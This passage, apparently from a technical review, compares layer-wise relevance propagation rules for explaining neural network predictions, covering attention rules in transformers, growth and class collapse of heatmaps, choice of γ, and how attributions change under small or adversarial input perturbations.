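where the $x'_j$ are the tokens that do the collecting and $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance under the weights $p_{ij}$. They state it for centred inputs, but their proof does not need that assumption. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and −1, the collecting token has the value 1, and the matching score is the product of the two values. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.76. The covariance is 0.42, so the scores add up to 0.76 + 2 × 0.42 = 1.60, about twice the output.

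Ali and colleagues remove the extra term by treating the attention weights as constants, which makes the layer linear. The two tokens then get relevances of 0.88 and −0.12. However, no relevance flows back through the matching scores, so the heatmap shows what the head collected from each token but not why it attended to those tokens.

AttnLRP splits each product's relevance equally between its two factors, so $a$ and $b$ get 3 each. Achtibat and colleagues derive this split from Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result fairly, using zero as the baseline. The split conserves the total, but relevance can still grow when the values nearly cancel in the head's weighted average.

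### Attention: softmax

Softmax causes a different problem. If all $N$ matching scores are zero, every weight is still $1/N$, so part of the output does not come from the scores. Older versions of LRP for transformers assigned all the relevance of the weights to the scores anyway. Some passed it through unchanged, while others split the constant part equally among the scores. A matching score near zero can then receive substantial relevance, and the layer below has to divide by that score.

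Suppose the first of two tokens has a matching score of 0.001, from contributions of +1.000 and −0.999, and the second has a score of 0. Both attention weights are then about 0.5. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the rule passes it on unchanged, the contributions receive 1,000 and −999, the same blow-up as at a sigmoid neuron.

Achtibat and colleagues use gradient × input for this one step and let the constant part absorb the rest. Leaving out the index $j$, their rule is

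$$R(q_i) = q_i\Big(R(p_i) - p_i\sum_k R(p_k)\Big)$$

The factor $q_i$ cancels the later division, so the contributions in the example get about 0.5 and −0.5. In one of their examples, a language model answers a question about how high climbers got on Mount Everest in 1922. The scores lay between −4 and 4 both under AttnLRP and when they treated the weights as constants. Both older softmax rules gave scores with magnitudes up to about 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

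*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes AttnLRP's attention rules as conserving relevance locally. At the softmax, this is true only if the total includes the relevance absorbed by the constant part. When one attention weight is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so almost no relevance reaches the matching scores, although the values still receive their half.

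Relevance can also grow under this rule. Adding the same number to every matching score changes the relevance but not the weights. With matching scores of 2 and 0, and a relevance of 1 on the first weight, the rule returns 0.24 and 0. Adding 18 to both scores, to give 20 and 18, changes the results to 2.4 and −2.1.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain why AttnLRP is numerically stable in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They prove that it can be computed as gradient × input on a slightly altered network. The altered network replaces each product $ab$ with $\tfrac12 ab$ plus a second $\tfrac12 ab$ that is treated as a constant, which keeps the value the same and halves the gradients. Every relevance is therefore an activation times a gradient, and small activations cancel just as they do under LRP-0 in a ReLU network. Their version also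 ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

### Do the repaired rules beat plain gradients?

Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing input tokens or image patches with a baseline value, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two resulting curves, and random heatmaps score about zero. For question answering on SQuAD, where the answer is a passage in a given text, they instead counted how often the most relevant token lay in the correct answer.

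| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2-7B, film reviews | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention weights constant | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP beats gradient × input by a wide margin in every column, but its lead in the first column has little to do with attention. For ViT-B-16, an image transformer, AttnLRP used LRP-γ in the linear layers, and the constant-weight method's score rose from 2.53 to 6.06 when it also used LRP-γ there. Achtibat and colleagues saw noise in the heatmaps of image transformers but not in those of language models, and suggest that this may be because text is discrete.

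The attention rules matter more in the language models. The difference is largest on Mixtral, which has more products and softmax functions because it routes each token to a few specialised subnetworks. On Mixtral, the constant-weight method did slightly worse than gradient × input. A heuristic that multiplies attention weights by their gradients came closer to AttnLRP, scoring 9.79 on Wikipedia and tying with it on Flan-T5-XL.

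Arras and colleagues tested relevance scores on 29,000 natural sentences in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The verb's subject determines the correct form, so it should get high relevance. The table gives the share of correctly predicted cases in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. "Gradient size" is the length of each token's gradient vector, without multiplication by the input.

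| Model | Random | Gradient × input | Gradient size | Attention weights constant | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| BERT-large | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

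Both repaired methods beat gradient × input on all six models, and on GPT-2 small gradient × input did worse than chance. Gradient size comes closer to the repaired methods. On BERT-base it ties with AttnLRP and is slightly ahead on a second measure, the rank of the subject's best-placed token. So the gradient of BERT-base contains useful information, and multiplying by the input loses much of it. The LayerNorm collapse may be one reason, since it affects the product of gradient and input but not the gradient's size.

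No method was best on every model. ALTI-Logit came first on both GPT-2 models, scoring 0.87 and 0.89. It traces the logit back through the attention heads but does not follow relevance through the feedforward layers. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking differs between model families. Their test also relies on the assumption that a model which picks the right verb form does so by using the subject, which is plausible but not certain.

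### Relevance for positions

A transformer needs extra information about word order. Some models add a position vector $P$ to each token's vector $E$, and others, including the Llama models, rotate the vectors from which they compute the matching scores. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods gave the positions no relevance of their own. For added vectors they use the usual rule for a sum:

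$$R(P) = \frac{P}{P + E + \varepsilon}\,R(P + E)$$

If a component has $E = 3$ and $P = -2$, a relevance of 1 is split into 3 and −2, so separating the two can itself increase the absolute relevance. For rotations, they continue from the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the matching scores. Finally, they sum each token's positive relevances over all layers and drop the negative ones, so the final heatmap does not conserve relevance even though the propagation does.

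On Llama 2-7B with film reviews, this raised the area under the activation curve from 0.779 for AttnLRP to 0.796. With Llama 3-8B, which had no special training for the tasks, the gains were 0.012 on multiple-choice questions and 0.003 on predicting the next word. For a smaller model, Tiny-LLaMa, Bakish and colleagues report that the full method reduced a related error measure by 39%, while a variant that uses only the positions reduced it by 51%.

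The improvement seems to depend on how the method combines the scores. Without the separate, positive-only sums for each layer, its result on Llama 2-7B fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. The paper does not compare the method with plain gradients.

### Relevance inside the model

Researchers also use relevance to find which components of a language model perform a task. Activation patching tests this directly by replacing one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and recording how the output changes, but it takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient, and relevance patching replaces the gradient with coefficients from LRP.

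*RelP* (2025) compares the two estimates with measured changes in the model's output on 100 prompts in which the model has to work out who receives something. The eight models tested come from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. Relevance patching was more accurate, particularly for the outputs of the feedforward layers and for the residual stream, the running sum that the skip connections carry through the model. Because the comparison uses measured effects, it does not depend on assumptions about which words ought to matter.

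## Which propagation rules limit the growth, and what do they cost?

LRP-0 passes back every contribution at full size, so two large contributions that cancelled in the forward pass return as two large scores. Other LRP rules divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs differently. Most of them reduce the growth, but their heatmaps no longer equal gradient × input, and some produce almost identical heatmaps for different classes.

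### LRP-ε: a larger denominator

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, write the rule as

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

Without a bias, an active neuron passes on the fraction $z_k/(z_k+\varepsilon)$ of its relevance, and the rest is lost. The signed total usually shrinks, although it can rise if most of the lost relevance was negative. The sign function matters for a linear output, which can be negative. If a logit is −1 and ε is 1, adding ε without the sign function would make the denominator zero.

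The ε-rule mainly reduces the relevance passed down by neurons that are barely active. With ε = 1, a neuron with contributions of +10 and −9.99 and a slope of 1 passes down a total absolute relevance of 0.2 instead of 19.99. For a neuron with contributions of +10 and −2 and the same slope, the total falls only from 12 to 10.7.

Because ε is a fixed amount, its effect depends on the scale of the activations. For a neuron with contributions of +10 and −9, an ε of 1 halves the amplification factor from 19 to 9.5. If the contributions are +1,000 and −900, the same ε only lowers the factor from 19 to 18.8. Practitioners usually choose an ε far below 1, and LRP-ε gave the same results as LRP-0 in the experiments of Kohlbrenner and colleagues.

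### LRP-γ and the positive-only rule

LRP-γ enlarges the positive weights before it computes the shares. With $w^+ = \max(0, w)$, the rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\,R_k$$

Without a bias, the denominator is $z_k + \gamma p_k$, where $p_k$ is the sum of the neuron's positive contributions. LRP-γ also enlarges the denominator, but in proportion to the positive contributions, so it works equally well at any scale of activation. The numerators of the positive contributions grow too, which keeps the signed total the same. Maess and colleagues show that every share shrinks in magnitude as γ increases, as long as the neuron has contributions of both signs.

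When γ becomes very large, the negative contributions drop out and only the positive-only rule remains:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^+}\,R_k$$

If the logit is positive, LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 produces no negative relevances, so the total absolute relevance equals the signed total and cannot grow.

The positive-only rule needs at least one positive contribution at every neuron that has relevance. In a ReLU network without biases, every active neuron has one, but some newer networks have activations of both signs. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* reports that in ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network of this kind, the rule lost a median of 45% of the logit. The loss occurred where a skip connection and its block both contributed negative values.

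### LRP-αβ: separate shares for each sign

Let $u_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ be the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, with $u^+ = \max(0,u)$ and $u^- = \max(0,-u)$. If $p_k$ is again the sum of neuron $k$'s positive contributions and $|n_k|$ is the size of its negative sum, the general rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k R_k\left(\frac{\alpha}{p_k}\,u_{jk}^+ - \frac{\beta}{|n_k|}\,u_{jk}^-\right), \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

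When a neuron has contributions of both signs, the αβ-rule (with α − β = 1) conserves the signed total relevance and multiplies the absolute relevance by α + β, however closely the contributions cancel. Some papers give β the opposite sign and require α + β = 1, so their α = 2, β = −1 is the same rule as α = 2, β = 1 here.

Conservation fails when a neuron has no negative contributions. Implementations then commonly drop the second term, and with α = 2 the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received. Ten such layers would multiply the signed total by 1,024. The optimal-transport paper fixes this by assigning all the relevance to the contributions of whichever sign is present.

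Even under the repaired rule, a tiny change in the weights can change the scores a lot. Suppose a network has $y_1 = 10x_1$, $y_2 = 10x_2$ and $f = 10y_1$. At (1, 1), the repaired rule gives scores of 100 and 0. If every missing connection gets a weight of −0.001, the output hardly changes, but with α = 2 the scores become about 500 and −400.

### R-LRP: no division by the neuron's sum

Relative LRP, or R-LRP, divides by the number of neurons instead of by their sums. For a dense layer with $N$ neurons below it, Nyiri and Gibaru define

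$$R_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k a_j w_{jk} R_k$$

In R-LRP, each neuron passes on its relevance multiplied by $z_k/N$ (leaving out the bias). This factor differs from neuron to neuron, so the signed total can change sign, although the R-LRP paper describes it as conserved up to a multiplicative factor. For example, $y_1 = x_1$, $y_2 = 2x_2$ and $f = 3y_1 - y_2$ together compute $3x_1 - 2x_2$. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the exact contributions are 3 and −2. R-LRP gives 0.75 and −1, so the total has the wrong sign and the weaker input gets the score with the larger magnitude.

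If the network computes the same function with $y_2 = x_2$ and $f = 3y_1 - 2y_2$, the scores are 0.75 and −0.5, which have the correct ratio. R-LRP's scores therefore depend on the scale of the hidden neurons. R-LRP also has no general limit on absolute relevance, because a neuron's amplification factor is the sum of its absolute contributions divided by $N$.

Nyiri and Gibaru say their method avoids small denominators, but they acknowledge skip connections as an exception. In residual networks, they found artefacts in the heatmaps when the two branches of a block had scores of different magnitude, so they rescale each branch to keep the total of its scores the same at both ends. This rescaling divides by a signed total, which can be close to zero.

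### The rules on the two-layer network

The network that reached the growth bound had $y_1 = \max(0, 10x_1 - 9x_2)$, $y_2 = \max(0, 10x_2 - 9x_1)$ and $f = 10y_1 - 9y_2$. At the input (1, 1), both hidden neurons and the output equal 1.

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Signed total | Absolute relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 181 | −180 | 1 | 361 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 45.25 | −45 | 0.25 | 90.25 |
| R-LRP | 45.25 | −45 | 0.25 | 90.25 |
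| LRP-γ, γ = 0.04 | 96.5 | −95.5 | 1 | 192 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3.98 | −2.98 | 1 | 6.95 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 5 | −4 | 1 | 9 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

LRP-ε divides every LRP-0 score by exactly 4, because all the neurons here have a sum of 1 and each layer therefore halves the relevance. Since every score shrinks by the same factor, a heatmap scaled to its largest score would look the same as with LRP-0. The absolute relevance is still 361 times the signed total. R-LRP gives the same numbers as LRP-ε by coincidence, because every activation is 1 and the layer below each neuron has two members.

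The other rules do change the result. With γ = 1, LRP-γ reduces the absolute relevance by a factor of about 50 and still shows the second input as opposing the output. The positive-only rule gives no relevance to $y_2$ at the first layer of the backward pass, then sends all the relevance of $y_1$ to $x_1$ at the next layer.

The positive-only map therefore completely hides the large effect of the second input, $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 1 to 100, and raising it by 1% lowers the output from 1 to −0.8. A user who saw only the scores 1 and 0 would conclude that the network ignores $x_2$.

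### Why maps for different classes become alike

Hiding opposing evidence also makes the heatmap less sensitive to the target class. Suppose the positive-only rule splits one neuron's relevance 70:30 between two lower neurons, and another neuron's 40:60. If one class starts from the first neuron and another class from the second, their maps are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). A second layer with the same shares changes the maps to (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). Each layer reduces the difference to 30% of its previous value, so after ten layers the maps differ by about six millionths.

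This happens because every column of the product $M^{(1)}M^{(2)}$ is a weighted average of the columns of $M^{(1)}$. Another layer averages these columns again, which brings them closer together. When all the columns are proportional to one another, the matrix has rank one, and the maps for different classes differ only in strength.

Sixt and colleagues prove this for an infinite product of non-negative matrices. The matrices must approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The two-layer network is an exception under the positive-only rule. Each hidden neuron has one positive input of its own, so the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles and never mix.

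Dense layers usually meet the conditions. Convolutions mix relevance across the image more slowly, because each neuron takes input from only a small patch. A 1 × 1 convolution acts on each position separately, so collapse can occur only within a position. But the grid in the last stage of ResNet-50 is only 7 × 7, so a few 3 × 3 convolutions are enough to mix relevance across nearly all of it.

If a network has only positive weights, LRP-0 gives the same maps as the positive-only rule, and the similarity between maps for different classes correctly reflects the network. That similarity is misleading when the network has negative weights that separate the classes and the positive-only rule discards them.

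#### The experiments

Sixt and colleagues tested attribution methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, using 200 images. They compared each method's heatmap for the correct class with its heatmap for a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The methods that the theory predicts will collapse scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

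They then started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured the angle between the vectors in each layer. Under LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the vectors kept pointing in different directions. Under all the other modified backward rules they tested, the cosine of the angle reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. With the positive-only rule, it exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

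LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, so allowing negative relevance is not enough to prevent convergence. Convergence was weaker on VGG-16 with α = 5 and β = 4, but Sixt and colleagues found that large values of α and β produce noisy maps.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* finds the same pattern on VGG-16. For 50 photographs, it ranks the pixels by absolute relevance, once for each of the two highest-scoring classes. The rank correlation between the two classes is 0.76 under LRP-0 and 1.00 under every other rule compared, including α = 2, β = 1. The two classes may well rely on similar pixels, but the LRP-0 result suggests that their rankings should not be identical.

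#### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, explains how the output differs from the output at a reference input. It keeps one backward signal for positive changes in a neuron, $r^+$, and another for negative changes, $r^-$. At a lower neuron whose activation is above its reference value, the signal is

$$r_j^+ = \sum_k \left(w_{jk}^+\, r_k^+ + w_{jk}^-\, r_k^-\right)$$

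where $w^-$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The two signals mix in each layer, and the second term can cancel part of the first. The argument about averages then no longer applies.

Sixt and colleagues checked this explanation by removing the mixing, so that $r^+$ passed only through positive weights and $r^-$ only through negative ones. The maps then converged, as the theory predicts. (On ResNet-50, numerical instabilities spoiled the measurement in the first layers.)

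Few people noticed the problem earlier because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet typically show a single object, so users rarely compare maps for two objects in one picture. The loss may also be harmless in some applications. For example, if local texture is enough to detect a disease in a brain scan, a map of low-level features can still be useful.

Some methods subtract the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the result more class-specific, but the two maps are nearly the same before the subtraction. Sixt and colleagues found that the normalised positive-only maps for a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel differed by less than 0.0004 in total.

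### How large should γ be?

LRP-γ lies between LRP-0 and the positive-only rule, so γ controls the trade-off between growth and target sensitivity. Maess and colleagues measured these two properties on a VGG16 network for ImageNet and a small MNIST network, with 100 images for each. They gave the MNIST network six convolutional layers, making it deeper than the task required, so that it would be hard to explain. In VGG16 they applied LRP-γ only in the first three blocks, with a special rule for pixels in the first layer.

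They compute three scores from the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the redistribution matrix:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}, \qquad \text{combined} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1}\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

On both networks, increasing γ raised stability and lowered sensitivity. At γ = 0.005 the example maps were noisy but differed between classes, and at γ = 0.3 they were clean but nearly the same for every class. The combined score was highest at γ = 0.04 on both networks, but other measures preferred larger values:

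| Measure | Best γ, VGG16 | Best γ, MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Entropy is low when a few pixels hold most of the absolute relevance. In their pixel-flipping test, Maess and colleagues removed the top 5% of the features and filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels. The test explains only one class per image, so it does not penalize a map that would look the same for every other class. This may be why it favours γ = 0.3 on VGG16, a setting where sensitivity is low.

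The combined score measures how evenly the matrix spreads over different directions, from 1 for a matrix of rank one to about 32 for 1,000 equally strong directions. One weakness is that it does not measure growth itself, since multiplying all the singular values by a thousand leaves it unchanged.

Both inflated and vanishing singular values can lower the score. In the lower layer of the two-layer network, LRP-0 has singular values of 19 and 1 because cancellation inflates one direction, and the score is only 1.001. With γ = 1, the singular values are 2.64 and 1, and the score rises to 1.07. In a deep network, a large γ lowers the score again because the smaller singular values vanish.

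At the best γ, the median score was 1.24 on VGG16 and 1.18 on the MNIST network. A single direction still accounts for about 65% and 72% of the sum of squared singular values (the inverse squares of the scores), so even the best setting is much closer to rank one than to a map with many independent patterns. Integrated gradients scored about the same, at 1.26 and 1.14.

A γ of 0.04 is a reasonable starting point for similar networks, but it isn't optimal for all networks, because they differ in depth and cancellation ratios.

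### Different rules in different layers

No single rule has to serve the whole network. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the choice of a rule for each layer as part of using the method. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the usual recipe for image classifiers, which they call a composite:

- In the dense layers near the output, use LRP-ε with a small ε, or LRP-0.
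- In the convolutional layers, use LRP-αβ, usually with α = 1 or 2.
- At the input, use a flat rule that divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs.

The dense layers combine features from the whole image and determine which class they support, so the signs matter most there. There are only a few dense layers, so growth can't compound much. There are more convolutional layers, and a rule that limits growth does less harm in them because relevance stays near the position where it arrived. This order also avoids the small denominators that can occur when LRP-0 is applied below LRP-αβ.

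Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the recipe by measuring the share of positive relevance that fell inside a box around the object. They used CaffeNet on about 10,000 Pascal VOC images, which often contain several kinds of object, and VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet images. Beforehand, they checked that hiding the object lowered the logit more than hiding the background did. The table gives the average share for all objects and for those whose box covers at most a quarter of the image.

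| Rule | VOC, small | VOC, all | ImageNet, small | ImageNet, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2 | 0.307 | 0.532 | 0.397 | 0.714 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 0.236 | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 |
| Positive-only everywhere | 0.163 | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.699 |
| Equal relevance for all pixels | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.128 | 0.547 |

The composite is best in every column. LRP-0 does better than the positive-only rule on Pascal VOC but worse on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's depth, which hurts LRP-0, and to Pascal VOC's multiple objects per image, which hurt the positive-only rule because it has poor target sensitivity. Both explanations fit the theory, but the experiment changes the network and the dataset together, so it cannot separate them.

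Using α = 2 everywhere gave 0.205 for small objects on Pascal VOC. For ImageNet the paper lists two different results under that rule, 0.368 and 0.332, so one label is probably wrong. Both are below the composite's 0.397.

This test ignores negative relevance and favors maps that cover the object, whether or not the network used all of it. It supports using the composite to locate objects, but is weaker evidence that the individual relevance scores are right.

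Sixt and colleagues found that the composite only partly restores target sensitivity. On VGG-16, the dense layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map, but relevance still converged in the convolutional layers, so the chosen class had little influence on which details stood out within a region. The composite did not prevent the global collapse on ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer and mixes relevance across the whole image in the small grid of its last stage.

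### Rules from optimal transport and game theory

Two proposals from 2026 derive propagation rules from more general principles. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* treats relevance as a flow through the network that must balance at every hidden neuron. It selects the balanced flow whose shares at each neuron match a chosen reference. Using the signed contributions as the reference gives LRP-0, and using only the positive ones gives the positive-only rule. The theory does not determine which reference is best, so the choice still depends on experiments.

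It also leads to a new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which compares the whole flow with the forward contributions instead of working from the top down. Suppose one input feeds two hidden neurons equally, and these contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. LRP sends 4 through the first neuron because it uses only the contributions in the last layer. The Sinkhorn rule sends 3.33 because it also uses the equal contributions in the layer below.

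The test on VGG-16 used 200 photographs. It blurred patches of each image once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, then measured the area between the two resulting curves.

| Rule | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| Positive-only | 0.431 | 0.16 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.431 | 0.26 |
| Sinkhorn, positive contributions | 0.329 | 22 |
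| Sinkhorn, both signs | 0.427 | 93 |

Both Sinkhorn versions took at least 80 times as long as any of the older rules and were less faithful than the positive-only rule and LRP-αβ. LRP-0 did poorly partly because the test adds up the scores in each patch, so positive and negative scores cancel.

A simpler variant was more faithful on ConvNeXt-Tiny, scoring 0.249 against 0.216 for the repaired positive-only rule. It lets α differ between neurons, and the most active neurons give the largest share of relevance to their positive contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, the absolute relevance reached 21 times the logit in the median case. On VGG-16, the variant avoids such growth by also giving positive relevance to negative contributions, so an input that reduced a neuron's activation can appear to support the output.

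*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game between two players who move through the network from the output to the input. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. One version of the game reproduces LRP-αβ. In it, ε acts as an option to stop early, which players use mostly at neurons that receive little input. A temperature setting controls how strongly the players favour the largest contributions.

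On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the version that located objects best placed 71.1% of its relevance on the object, compared with 64.4% for the best existing method. The test used 565 images, separate from those used to search 2,021 configurations across all the methods. The existing LRP rules remained more faithful in pixel-flipping. The sharper maps were also less stable. They scored 0.729 on a measure of the largest change under small input perturbations, compared with 0.166 for ordinary LRP-αβ.

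## How much do heatmaps change when the input barely changes?

In the two-layer network that reached the growth bound, $f = 10y_1 - 9y_2$, the heatmap can jump while the output changes continuously. If $x_2$ stays at 1 and $x_1$ rises from 1, the second hidden neuron, $y_2 = \max(0, 10x_2 - 9x_1)$, switches off at $x_1 = 10/9$. Just below that point, the function is $181x_1 - 180x_2$, and gradient × input gives scores of 201.1 and −180. Just above it, the function is $100x_1 - 90x_2$, and the scores are 111.1 and −90. Both pairs add up to the output of 21.1, but the total absolute relevance drops from 381 to 201.

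The jump comes from cancellation inside the neuron that switches off. At its threshold, this neuron has contributions of +10 and −10, so its output is zero. The network's output has a slope of −9 with respect to the neuron's output, so the neuron passes −90 to $x_2$ and +90 to $x_1$ until it switches off, when both amounts disappear. Without a bias, every ReLU neuron at its threshold has a cancellation ratio of exactly 1, and larger contributions allow a larger jump.

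In a large network, one neuron usually matters far less than this. But a slight change to a photograph can switch many neurons on or off at once, and where gradients have shattered, the new scores may be almost unrelated to the old ones.

### Three measures and what scaling does to them

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate. It resembles the worst-case ratio of Montavon and colleagues, but the search covers only inputs $\tilde x$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$:

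$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\lVert \tilde x - x\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \frac{\lVert R(\tilde x) - R(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert \tilde x - x\rVert_2}$$

In the two-layer network, an input at a small distance $s$ below the border has a ratio of about $127/s$, because the jump has length 127. The estimate for gradient × input in a ReLU network therefore depends heavily on how close the input is to a border.

Maximum sensitivity leaves out the division by distance and takes the largest change in the heatmap within a given radius. *Playing the Network Backward* uses a version that removes the signs and scales each heatmap to its largest score before comparing:

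$$\text{MaxS}(x) = \max_{k = 1,\dots,50} \frac{\lVert \psi(x + \xi_k) - \psi(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert \psi(x)\rVert_2}, \qquad \psi(x) = \frac{|R(x)|}{\max_i |R_i(x)|}$$

The $\xi_k$ are 50 patterns of random noise, with every input value changed by at most 0.2.

Relative stability, which *Rethinking stability for attribution-based explanations* (2022) introduced, compares percentage changes:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; \frac{\left\lVert \big(R(\tilde x) - R(x)\big) / R(x) \right\rVert}{\max\big(\left\lVert (\tilde x - x)/x \right\rVert,\, \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

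The inner divisions are done separately for each feature, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps the denominator above zero. The search covers nearby inputs with the same predicted class. A pixel whose relevance rises from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one whose relevance rises from 100 to 200, so pixels with almost no relevance can dominate the result.

The table applies these measures to a single step of 0.001 across the border in the two-layer network.

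| Measure | Value | Value if the logit were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change in the scores | 127 | 1,270 |
| Ratio in the local Lipschitz estimate | 127,000 | 1.27 million |
| Ratio in relative stability | 745 | 745 |
| Change in the scaled heatmap, as in MaxS | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Change in the ranking of the features | none | none |

Halving the step would double both ratios and leave the other rows almost unchanged. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe their estimate as unitless, but for gradient × input it grows with the logit, so comparing it across networks or methods whose scores differ in size is risky.

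Scaling can hide instability. The jump nearly halves both scores, but a plot scaled to its largest score looks almost the same on either side of the border. Removing the signs hides even more. In the ten-layer tent map, the score went from −307.2 to +306.8 between two almost identical inputs, which would be no change under MaxS.

Dividing a heatmap by its largest score can also exaggerate a change. Suppose one pixel has a relevance of 10 and 10,000 others have 5 each. If the first pixel rises to 20, the unscaled heatmap, treated as a vector, changes by 2% of its length. In the scaled heatmap, the other pixels fall from 0.5 to 0.25, which is a change of 50% of its length.

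### Random noise and worst cases

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, compared random changes to an image with changes designed to alter its heatmap. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled correctly, and produced the heatmaps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They limited how much each pixel value could change and required the predicted class to stay the same.

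They made the random changes by moving every pixel value up or down by the full limit. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, under each of the three methods. Two unrelated rankings of about 50,000 pixels would share only about 2% of their top 1,000, so the noise did not completely randomize the ranking. Ghorbani and colleagues add that small areas of the heatmaps changed, but the overall shape did not change much.

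Ghorbani and colleagues refined each designed perturbation over 300 small steps. One version lowered the scores of the pixels that had mattered most, another moved the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third drew relevance into a chosen region. These steps need the slope of the gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so they used a smooth substitute for ReLU to find the perturbation and then tested the resulting image on the original network. The first two versions disturbed the rankings far more than random noise of the same size. The third shifted the heatmap of a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

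Their analysis of a single neuron suggests why a search does so much more damage than noise. If the output is $S = g(w^\top x)$ for a smooth function $g$, a small change $\delta$ in the input changes every entry of the gradient by the same fraction:

$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

Suppose $w$ has length 1 and $d$ entries of equal size. If each feature moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, $w^\top\delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$ in size, because most of the terms cancel. If each feature instead moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ is $\epsilon\sqrt d$. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, this is about 388 times as large as the typical random change.

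This model explains how much a heatmap changes better than it explains how the pattern changes. In the model, every entry changes by the same fraction, so the pattern stays the same, and the scores of Ghorbani and colleagues, which they normalise to sum to 1, would not change. The pattern can change only if the network has at least two neurons whose weights point in different directions.

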